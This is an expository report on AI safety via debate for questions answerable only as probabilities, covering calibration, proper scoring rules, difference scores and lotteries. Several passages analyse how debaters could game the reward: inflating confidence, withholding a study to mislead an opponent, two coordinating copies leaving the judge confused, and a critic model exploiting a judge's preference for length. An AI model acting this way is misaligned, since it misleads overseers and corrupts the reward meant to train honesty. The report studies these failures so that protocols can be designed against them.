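# Judging debates when the facts are known only as probabilities

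## What is an AI debate, and what changes when the truth is only a probability?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward from which the debaters learn. "Debate" can also mean that several models discuss a question as a group and then vote. This report is about the version with a judge, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls "judge-mediated debate".

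The basic game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

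After training, nobody has to hold the debate. The trained system gives its opening answer and stops there.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument from a very large tree of possible arguments. The reason to trust that line is that each side had every incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

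A mathematical example shows how debate could help a weak judge settle questions it couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below one million. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. Because her total is too high, at least one of these counts must be too high as well, and Bob points to it. They repeat this until Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues used an argument of this type to prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to short computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of all problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

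When judges and debaters are imperfect, the proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this hypothesis as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope training will push both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Researchers now train language models this way. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe runs at Google DeepMind in which one debater solves a competition mathematics problem, a second attacks the solution, and a language model rules the solution correct or incorrect. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward in place of a person.) They chose mathematics largely because known answers let them measure how well debate worked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through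 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but gave weaker model judges no comparable gain in most settings.

Verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" suit questions whose answers somebody can look up, but for many other questions the best available answer is a probability. The 2018 game allows such answers, since an answer may be any sentence of moderate length, including "70% likely". However, they can be harder to refute. Bob can refute Alice's miscount of the primes by finding a false statement, but an argument for an inflated probability may not contain one. For example, a debater can describe four clinical trials accurately and then draw too strong a conclusion from them, so the opponent has no false step to point to and can only argue that the probability is too high.

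### Four sources of uncertainty

A question may be uncertain because the event has not happened yet, as with rain tomorrow, or because the result is hidden, as with a coin that has landed out of sight. Irving and colleagues give the coin as a case where debate is useless, since no argument can establish heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. The honest answer is a probability based on the present evidence, which is 50% for an ordinary coin and, for rain, whatever the weather records and models support. If debaters argue about a forecast by simulating the future one step at a time, with some randomness in each step, a dishonest debater can choose the random part so that every step looks plausible but the end state is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how a natural debate protocol should deal with this.

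When evidence is incomplete or statistical, the fact already exists but the data do not settle it. A large British trial called RECOVERY gave some patients hospitalised with COVID-19 plasma donated by people who had recovered, and 24% of patients died within 28 days both with the plasma and without it. The trial's investigators reported no benefit. Hamilton, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Is convalescent plasma futile in COVID-19?*, re-analysed the same counts with Bayesian methods, which start with a prior probability and update it on the data. They estimated a probability of around 65% that plasma lowered mortality at all, and about 19% that it saved at least one life per hundred patients treated. Using four different priors, from optimistic to pessimistic, changed these figures by only a few points. Since "does it work?" can refer to either outcome, an honest answer has to give the probability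 and say which outcome it is for.

Statistical evidence is also hard to handle in a debate that follows one line of argument, because many judgements depend on adding up several. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

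Judges add a different kind of uncertainty, because two careful people can read the same study and disagree about whether it is sound. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore model human judgement as a random oracle, a source that is asked one question at a time and may answer the same question yes on one occasion and no on another. In their example, a debater reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study as clearly flawed. The debater must state how likely a human rater is to agree, and says three quarters. If the opponent objects, a group of raters is asked, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest answer is a forecast of what people will say, so a debater who is certain that the study is flawed might still answer three quarters.

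Finally, the answer may follow from things everyone knows but be too hard to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts an unseen coin toss, which only observation can settle, with a distant digit of pi, which enough thinking could settle. If the digit is too far out for anyone to compute, the paper treats about 10% as the reasonable probability that it is a 7, because about 10% of similar claims are true. Standard probability theory rules out this answer. It requires anything that follows logically from a statement to be at least as probable as that statement. If the digit is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited time cannot meet that standard. In a debate, the hard case is an argument that neither side can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation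 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by having one debater assign probabilities to the other's claims.

Real questions usually mix these sources. A drug trial leaves statistical doubt about the drug's effect, and reviewers may disagree about whether the trial was sound.

### Credence, calibration and overconfidence

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes credences as strengths of belief, as when a speaker is fairly confident of living until the next conference but less confident that the talk will go well. A person is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability should be true.

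*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes an early check of this kind. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 forecasts by the stated probability of rain and counted how often rain followed.

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

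The forecasts were informative, since it rained more often as the stated probability rose. But in every row except the lowest, the forecasts overestimated how often it would rain, and when the stated probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Each row has 17 forecasts on average, so the percentages are rough. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier noted that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%. A debater who says 95% may know more than one who says 70%, and the higher number is fine if the evidence supports it.

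Wrong claims and overconfident claims need separate treatment. "It will rain today" is wrong if the day stays dry. A claim is overconfident if its stated probability is more extreme than the evidence supports, whether or not it rains. It rained on only half of the days when Brier's forecasts gave rain a chance of 80% or more, but anyone who looked at just one of the rainy days would have thought the forecast was good. Similarly, a dry day does not refute a 70% forecast, which allows for three dry days in ten. A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration, so showing that the stated probabilities are too high takes a long series of claims or an independent look at the evidence.

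Overconfidence differs from lying, too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that most debate experiments use questions with known answers and count the debater on the incorrect side as the liar. But lying ordinarily means saying something you believe is false. A debater who sincerely holds a false belief may argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth, and then the liar's supposed disadvantage disappears. The same worry applies to a debater who sincerely believes a probability that is too high. Debates about probabilities therefore need a stricter standard of honesty than sincerity. An honest debater must state the probability that its evidence supports and not misstate that evidence.

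### Admitting ignorance

In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues would already instruct the judge to reward a debater that admits it cannot answer a question, provided it can defend the claim that ignorance is justified. On the holiday question, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. A more formal example is a board game that the debaters can discuss for only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will run too long to settle, so they play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold him off. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question had an answer; otherwise, Alice's claim of ignorance stands.

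It is essential that debaters have to defend a plea of ignorance. If "nobody can know" beat every substantive answer, debaters would learn to give it to every question, and Irving and colleagues say that debate would then be useless. They add that designers would notice a debater that always pleads ignorance, but might not notice one that answers confidently when it should plead ignorance, if its opponent cannot win by pointing this out.

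That undetected half is the failure to worry about when the evidence supports only a probability. A debater who answers "70%" partly admits ignorance, so one opponent may say that the evidence proves much more and another that it proves nothing. A plain "I don't know" conveys less than "70%" does. It also differs from "50%", which is a precise and well-supported answer for a fair coin. Irving and colleagues recognized that probabilistic arguments need special handling. They suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They also warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

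### Evidence without an explanation

The first serious experiments with human debaters avoided much of this difficulty. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, describes debates over short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted questions with one clearly right answer. Several promising ones turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for a different answer, and the team hoped that changing the set-up would often leave only one correct answer. They also wanted the debaters to know the answer from understanding the problem, not just from observation.

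A question about slinkies, the loose spring toys, led them to that second condition. Videos showed beyond doubt how the slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues write that they neither expect nor require debate to work when a debater can offer only empirical evidence and no reason. This fits their wider aim. They wanted the judge to settle a debate by examining one small claim inside an argument, because weighing the overall strength of two large arguments is much harder and seems less likely to work in fields the judge does not understand. An explanation gives a debater more parts to attack than a bare observation does.

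This restriction was sensible for experimenters trying to isolate one problem at a time, but it excludes much of medicine and social science. A trial can give good evidence that a treatment works before anyone knows how, and that evidence is mostly counts. Success in debates about floating ice would be little evidence that a judge can tell a fair reading of such counts from an inflated one.

### Alice, Bob and the drug

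Suppose the question is whether a new drug lowers mortality. The only evidence is a few trials that suggest a benefit but don't establish it, and a careful reading of them all gives a probability of 70%. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, have read the trials, but the judge has not. Alice says the probability is 70%, and Bob says it is 95%.

Alice and Bob both report the trials accurately, and both think the drug probably works. They disagree only about how sure to be. Alice is the honest debater. Bob is overconfident, and the judge cannot tell whether he believes his higher figure or picked it to impress. Among a hundred drugs with evidence like this, about 70 would lower mortality, which matches Alice's number and is far below Bob's. But the judge has only one drug to rule on. If a larger trial later settles the matter, there is a 70% chance that it will find a benefit, in which case Bob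 will have been more confident of the correct answer.

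## Which scores reward calibrated claims, and which reward confident ones?

Suppose a larger trial settles whether the drug lowers mortality, and the debate's organisers score Alice's 70% and Bob's 95% against the result. The result counts as 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. Under the simplest rule, the person whose figure is nearer to the result wins, so Bob wins whenever the drug works, and Alice wins otherwise. Since 70% of drugs with evidence like this work, Bob wins 70% of such debates.

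Alice can win more often by claiming a higher probability than she believes. If she says 96%, she wins whenever the drug works. Bob can answer with 97%, and they keep raising their figures until both say 100%. They then tie every time, and neither wants to go lower, because a debater with the lower figure wins only when the drug fails. The same thing would happen if the evidence supported 55% or 90%, so the debate becomes only about whether the claim is more probable than not, rather than how probable it is.

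A gentler rule charges each debater the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated figure and the result. Alice pays 0.30 if the drug works and 0.70 if it fails, which averages 0.42. Bob pays 0.05 or 0.95, which averages 0.32, so he leads again. A debater who reports r when the true chance is p pays, on average,

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

For any p above one half, the expected error falls as r rises, so a report of 100% minimizes it. Absolute error is more useful for uncertain quantities such as next month's demand, where, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, it rewards a forecaster for reporting the median. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and is scored 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the median is 1, so absolute error rewards a report of 100%.

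### Squaring the error

The Brier score squares the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Alice scores 0.09 if the drug works and 0.49 if it fails, which averages 0.21. Bob scores 0.0025 or 0.9025, which averages 0.2725, so Alice now leads. Bob still gets the better score in seven debates out of ten, but he beats her by only 0.0875 when the drug works and loses by 0.4125 when it fails.

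Some algebra shows why this is no accident of the numbers. The average cost of reporting r when the true chance is p is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and it measures the randomness that no reading of these trials can remove. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero for Alice and 0.25² = 0.0625 for Bob, which is the difference between their expected scores.

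The Brier score does not favour caution. If the trials had supported 95%, Bob would have received no penalty for misreporting and Alice would have received the 0.0625. With the actual figure of 70%, a debater who said 45% to look modest would receive the same penalty for misreporting as Bob. Better evidence also lowers the part of the penalty that remains even with accurate reporting. Suppose a laboratory result splits these drugs into two equal groups, one that works 95% of the time and one that works 45% of the time. Reporting the right figure for each group gives an average penalty of 0.1475, down from 0.21. Confident claims therefore do well under the Brier score when the debater has evidence for them.

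A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their credence, and strictly proper if every other report makes it worse. The standard reference, *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007), describes the aim of forecasting as making predictions as sharp (concentrated on few outcomes) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

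Gneiting and Raftery also prove which rules are strictly proper. For a yes-or-no question, this depends on the curve showing an honest debater's average reward at each value of p. If the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, the curve is 1 − p(1 − p), which sags to 0.75 in the middle and rises to 1 at both ends. A debater who reports r gets the rewards given by the straight line that touches the curve at r. That line lies below the curve everywhere else, so the debater does best by reporting their credence. Apart from technical exceptions, every strictly proper rule corresponds to a curve that sags in this way, and every such curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many of them.

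### How hard to punish extreme claims

The log score, the other common choice, is the logarithm of the probability that the debater gave to what happened. In base 2, which measures the score in bits, Alice gets −0.51 if the drug works and −1.74 if it fails, for an average of −0.88. Bob gets −0.07 or −4.32, for an average of −1.35. Higher is better, so Alice leads by 0.47 bits.

When the evidence supports a probability p, the expected log score of a report r is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p. Misreporting lowers a debater's expected score by p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The corresponding loss under the Brier score is (r − p)², which grows very differently near 0 and 1. The next table shows the average loss for each report when the evidence supports 70%.

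| Report | Brier price of misreporting | Log price of misreporting (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.063 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.084 | 1.12 |
| 99.9% | 0.089 | 2.11 |
| 100% | 0.090 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a debater who has already said 95% risks little more by saying 100%. Under the log score, a single false claim of certainty receives an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. This is useful when the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% risk matters, as with a fatal side effect. In training, however, one infinite penalty would outweigh all the other scores. A designer could avoid this by allowing only reports between, say, 1% and 99%.

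Strictly proper scores all give the best average result for reporting the true chance, but they can rank two wrong reports differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true chance is again 70%, one forecaster says 90% and another says 51%. The 51% forecast does better on average under the Brier score, because its squared distance from the true chance is smaller (0.19² against 0.20²). The 90% forecast does better under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. When both debaters have misjudged the evidence, the organiser's choice of score can therefore determine whether the overcautious or the overconfident one loses.

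### Paying the difference

Proper scores evaluate each forecaster separately, whereas debate is zero-sum. The two are compatible if each debater's reward is their own score minus the opponent's. With the Brier score, Alice's reward is Bob's penalty minus her own. She loses 0.0875 when the drug works and gains 0.4125 when it fails, for an average gain of 0.0625. Bob's rewards are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

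If Alice and Bob submit their probabilities at the same time, Alice can't affect Bob's score, so she maximises the expected difference between their scores by maximising her own expected score. Because the scoring rule is proper, she does this by reporting the probability she believes, whatever Bob reports. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, used this principle to design payments for any number of forecasters, basing each forecaster's payment on their own score minus the average of the others' scores.

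The argument holds even if Bob knows things that Alice doesn't, so that his figure tends to be high when the drug works, because she still cannot change the subtracted term. Multiplying, however, can reward overconfidence. Witkowski et al. consider a forecaster whose payment is her own Brier-based reward multiplied by a colleague's report. If she thinks the colleague always reports 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, she expects to earn nothing when it doesn't happen, so she does best to report 100%.

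Giving each debater a share of the total score also biases their reports, because the total depends on the outcome and dividing by it weights some outcomes more than others. Gneiting and Raftery describe a related problem with the "skill scores" that weather forecasters use, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest possible improvement. These scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate.

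### When the report changes something else

The case for difference scores holds only if Alice's figure affects nothing but her own score. In an ordinary debate, where the two sides take turns and reply to each other, she may also influence Bob. Suppose he hears her figure first and moves halfway towards it from his 95%. If she honestly says 70%, he ends at 82.5% and her average margin is 0.0156. If she says 78%, he ends at 86.5% and her margin rises to 0.0208. Exaggerating adds 0.0064 to her own penalty but about 0.0116 to Bob's. His rises more because he starts further from the truth, and each extra point of error adds more to a squared penalty when the error is already large.

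Sealed, simultaneous reports stop this trick, but a debater can still mislead the opponent with arguments earlier in the debate. Under an ordinary proper score, Alice's score doesn't depend on Bob's accuracy. A difference score rewards her for his mistakes, so she has a reason to withhold a study that would have corrected him.

Reports can also influence the result. The theory of proper scores has long assumed that they don't, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956. Suppose that Bob's confident 95% persuades doctors to give the drug earlier in the illness, and that early treatment raises the chance of success to 90%. Bob's expected penalty for misreporting falls to 0.0025 and Alice's rises to 0.04. Bob now leads, although Alice read the original evidence correctly.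 Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast can affect its own outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. For yes-or-no questions where this influence is limited, they can design scores that make the best report as close as desired to one that is accurate once announced. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scores can reward an expert for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

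The convex curve that makes a score proper also gives forecasters an incentive to manipulate decisions, because honest forecasters score higher on predictable questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to medicine. A hospital must choose between a treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 25% of the time. It asks an adviser for both figures, picks the treatment with the higher one, and gives the adviser a log score based on the result. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the hospital picks the better treatment and the adviser's score averages −1. If the adviser instead says that the better treatment succeeds only 20% of the time, the hospital picks the worse one, and the adviser's honest figure of 25% gets a higher average score, −0.81.

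Difference scores solve this problem. With two advisers, any gain from a more predictable choice goes to both and cancels out. Hudson proves that, under suitable rules for combining the advice, the hospital picks the better treatment in every equilibrium and both advisers report honestly about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes and advisers alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for debaters who disagree. However, a small simulation in which the two predictions differed gave similar results. The method also requires a separate forecast for each treatment and addresses only influence through the choice between them, so it wouldn't prevent Bob's 95% forecast from making the drug itself work better.

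### Debaters who care about more than the average

Under a proper score, a debater gets the best average score by reporting her true probability, but this encourages honesty only if she wants the best average. Suppose Alice believes a claim is 70% likely to be true, and her reward is 1 minus her Brier score. If she dislikes risk and values the reward at its square root, her best report is about 65%, because moving towards the middle makes her results less variable. If she likes risk and values the reward at its square, her best report is 100%.

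When only the top score wins a prize, whatever the margin, a debater will accept a worse average score for a better chance of finishing first. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who want both a good proper score and to beat a rival, and finds that they should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. People whose private beliefs are well calibrated can therefore look overconfident, as can anyone who takes their reports at face value.

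Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision maker who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it and remain calibrated. This works as long as the reports still vary with the evidence. In the race between Alice and Bob described at the start, both end up saying 100% whether the evidence supports 55% or 90%, so the decision maker can't recover the original figure.

With more than two contestants, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a single event with a true chance of 50% and three forecasters, who say 10%, 50% and 90%. The forecaster who says 50% is right but can never win, because one of the others is always nearer to the result. The same forecaster would win half the time by switching to 0% or 100%.

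Real contestants do this. The data-science company Kaggle runs an annual competition to predict US college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such tactics hurt the organiser by distorting the forecasts and diverting contestants' effort from predicting the events to predicting each other.

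Rewards can also pull forecasts towards what everybody already believed. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares contests with markets in which forecasters want to look well informed. Contests make their forecasts too different from one another. When people in the market expect honest forecasts, the wish to look informed pulls forecasts towards the shared prior belief.

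Awarding the win to the debater with the best total Brier score can reward exaggeration, even over a long series of questions. Suppose two debaters give the same honest 70% on each of a hundred questions. If one of them raises a single answer to 71%, the other ninety-nine questions tie, and the exaggerator wins if the event in that question happens, which it does 70% of the time.

Rivals seldom give identical figures, and *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that this helps keep their reports honest. Two forecasters will report roughly what they believe if they are closely matched and sufficiently unsure of each other's reports. When one is far ahead, she again has reason to misreport, however long the series. In the paper's example, the leader knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular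 way, while her rivals say 50% throughout. If she reports 90%, she wins as long as more than 70% of the events go the expected way, since 70% is halfway between her figure and theirs. If she reports 70%, she needs only 60%, so she is more likely to win, though by a smaller expected margin.

The same reasoning would push Alice's reports towards Bob's. Over a long series of drugs like this one, with Bob always saying 95%, her honest 70% beats him if fewer than 82.5% of the drugs work. Reporting 80% would raise that threshold to 87.5%. Alice, the better debater, therefore has a reason to become overconfident too, because the prize depends on whether she beats Bob, not by how much. Developers who trained several debaters and kept only the top scorer would be running this kind of contest, even if they used a proper score for each debate.

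### A lottery that keeps forecasters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with a single prize cannot always give forecasters a strict reason to be truthful unless chance plays a part in choosing the winner. Without chance, the contest has only a few possible results, but a credence can be any number from 0 to 1, so some changes to a report make no difference to who wins.

Their solution is to draw lots, with better forecasts earning better odds. For two debaters and the Brier score, Alice's chance of winning is

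½ + ½ × (Bob's Brier cost − Alice's Brier cost).

Her chance of winning the prize is 45.6% if the drug works and 70.6% if it fails. Weighted by her credence in each case, her overall chance is about 53%. This chance is a difference score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is highest when she reports her true credence. If she copied Bob's 95%, it would drop to 50%. Her attitude to risk no longer matters, because she either gets the prize or doesn't, and anyone who wants it prefers a higher chance of getting it.

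A 53% chance is a small reward for being right, but truthful contests can't do much better. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues show that if a contest ever gives the more accurate forecaster a better chance than their lottery does, it must either give up strict truthfulness or sometimes favour the less accurate forecaster. They assume that the contest treats both forecasters alike and that its odds vary smoothly with the reports. They also show that no such contest can rank forecasters by the log score, because the log score's penalties have no limit and a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

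With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the better forecaster's chance of the prize approaches certainty, provided that the events are independent and forecasters treat them as such. An early analysis implied that picking a nearly best forecaster from a field of 100 would take about a million events. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number needed grows only slightly faster than the size of the field, and they designed an approximately truthful alternative for which it grows with the logarithm of the field's size. With only two debaters, the number needed depends mainly on how far apart they are in accuracy.

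Developers rarely need the lottery when training AI, because the reward is a number and they can set it to the difference directly. This gives the same incentive without the lottery's added randomness, as long as the training method maximises average reward.

### How many debates it takes to notice

Even without a lottery, the honest debater's edge is small compared with the luck in a single debate. Under the Brier difference score, Alice gains 0.0625 on average, but in each debate she scores either −0.0875 or +0.4125. The standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is 0.229. Over n debates, the standard error (the uncertainty in her average) is 0.229 divided by the square root of n. Her expected edge therefore exceeds two standard errors when n is greater than (2 × 0.229 / 0.0625)², or about 54.

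Over such a series, Alice is ahead whenever more than 17.5% of the drugs fail, and about 30% should fail. She is behind 70% of the time after one debate, about 15% of the time after ten, and about 2% of the time after 54.

More generally, if Alice reports the correct chance p and Bob's figure is off by d, the number of debates needed is about 16p(1 − p)/d². Halving Bob's overconfidence therefore quadruples the number. Counting lottery wins requires far more debates because the draw adds more randomness.

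| Bob's report when the evidence supports 70% | Average edge for Alice | Debates needed, paying the difference | Debates needed, counting lottery wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0625 | 54 | about 1,000 |
| 85% | 0.0225 | 150 | about 7,900 |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 336 | about 40,000 |

The log score separates the pair a little faster when Bob says 95%, in about 36 debates, because it penalizes him more when the drug fails.

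All these figures assume that the debates are independent. Ten drugs that share one mechanism may succeed or fail together, and then the organiser learns little more from ten debates about them than from one. Fifty-four or even 336 debates is a small number for a training run with thousands of independent questions. Mild overconfidence is harder to correct when each result takes years to arrive, as in drug trials.

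### A proper score for the judge only

Some debate experiments already use a proper score, but they apply it to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates at New York University about short science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The organisers assigned one answer to each debater, and after every round the judge stated a probability for each and either stopped or asked for another round. They scored the judge by

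log₂(final probability on the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds),

and each debater by

log₂(judge's final probability on that debater's assigned answer).

The judge's score is a log score minus a penalty of 0.05 per round. When the judge decides what probability to report, the penalty for past rounds is already fixed, so the score remains strictly proper. A judge who believes 70% and reports 95% loses 0.47 bits on average, about the same as the penalty for nine extra rounds. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised the judge's confidence by only two percentage points. A judge who says 50–50 and stops immediately scores −1, and the average judge scored lower than that in three of the experiment's four settings.

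The experiment's leaderboards slightly weakened the formula's incentive to be honest. The organisers asked participants to maximise their average score, and judges who tried to do that had every reason to report honestly. But the leaderboards ranked participants by that average, so anyone who cared more about finishing first had the motive to exaggerate that Lichtendahl and Winkler describe.

The debaters' formula looks similar, but it rewards confidence rather than calibration. Suppose it were used for the drug, with one debater assigned to argue that the drug works. That debater would score −0.51 if the judge ended at 70% and −0.07 if the judge ended at 95%. Alice and Bob earned the same two scores under the log score when the drug worked, but Bob's extra confidence gave him a score of −4.32 when it failed. The debater gets −0.07 whether the drug works or not, because the formula doesn't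 include the result. The debater always scores higher when the judge is more convinced, and so would prefer the judge to end at 99% however weak the evidence.

The debaters also don't submit probabilities of their own to be scored. If one of them said "I'd put it at 70%", the remark would affect the score only by influencing the judge.

This pair of scores is also not zero-sum. The two debaters' scores add up to −2 if the judge ends at 50%, −2.25 at 70% and −4.40 at 95%. Each debater still scores higher by persuading the judge, but their combined score is highest when the judge learns nothing. Two debaters who could coordinate, such as two copies of one model, would therefore have a reason to leave the judge confused. Michael and colleagues don't report debaters doing this, and their human debaters were competing for places on a leaderboard.

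A well-calibrated judge limits the damage from inflated claims. A judge who knows that both sides are advocates will discount a debater's "95%" and look at the evidence behind it. Debaters then gain nothing by overstating their confidence, but they also gain nothing by reporting it honestly. If they have shown little useful information, the judge's final probability can be perfectly calibrated and still be close to 50%.

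To make debaters calibrated, organisers must also have each one commit to a probability, then score it against something the debater can't change by arguing. Michael and colleagues could have done this, since they knew the right answers. Many real questions have no answer key, and for those the organisers need something else to score against.

Constant-sum rewards are no substitute for this step. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes Google DeepMind runs in which the judge model votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder, so if the solver wins six of the eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery also splits a total of 1 between two debaters, but it computes the split from stated probabilities and a known result, while the DeepMind split depends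 only on the judge's opinion. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length.

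## What can a claim be scored against if the truth never arrives?

Suppose nobody ever runs the larger trial that would settle whether the drug lowers mortality. The organisers can still score Alice's 70% and Bob's 95% against an imperfect record of the outcome, a random check on part of the claim, the judge's later belief, or other people's reports. Under a proper scoring rule, a debater does best by reporting the value she expects whichever target they choose to have. That value may differ from the probability her evidence supports.

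### A record that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a registry lists which drugs work, and 10% of its entries are wrong in either direction. If a drug has a 70% chance of working, the chance that the registry lists it as working is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Under a Brier or log score based on the registry, a report of 66% therefore scores best on average. With the same error rate, the best report for a certain claim is 90%, while for a 50% claim it is still 50%, so debaters who know about the errors will move their reports towards 50%. Alice loses little if she stays at 70%. Her average lead over Bob under the Brier score grows from 0.0625 to 0.0825, because the errors worsen his score more than hers, as his claim is more extreme.

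Errors that all go in one direction can do more damage. Suppose the registry lists every drug that works but also half of those that don't, perhaps because disappointing results often go unpublished. A drug with a 70% chance of working then has an 85% chance of being on the list. Bob's 95% is closer to that than Alice's 70%, so Bob wins on average even though he is overconfident.

Organisers who know the error rates can correct for them. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapt a method that machine-learning researchers use to train on mislabelled data. With 10% errors in both directions, their surrogate score is

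(0.9 × score for the recorded result − 0.1 × score for the opposite result) / 0.8.

Alice's ordinary Brier score is 0.09 if the drug works and 0.49 if it fails. Her surrogate score is 0.04 if the registry records a success and 0.54 if it records a failure. When the drug works, the registry is right 90% of the time, so her surrogate score averages 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.09. When the drug fails, the same calculation gives 0.49. Both averages match the scores she would get with a perfect registry, so her best report is again 70%. A more general formula handles unequal error rates, including those of the registry that lists half the failures.

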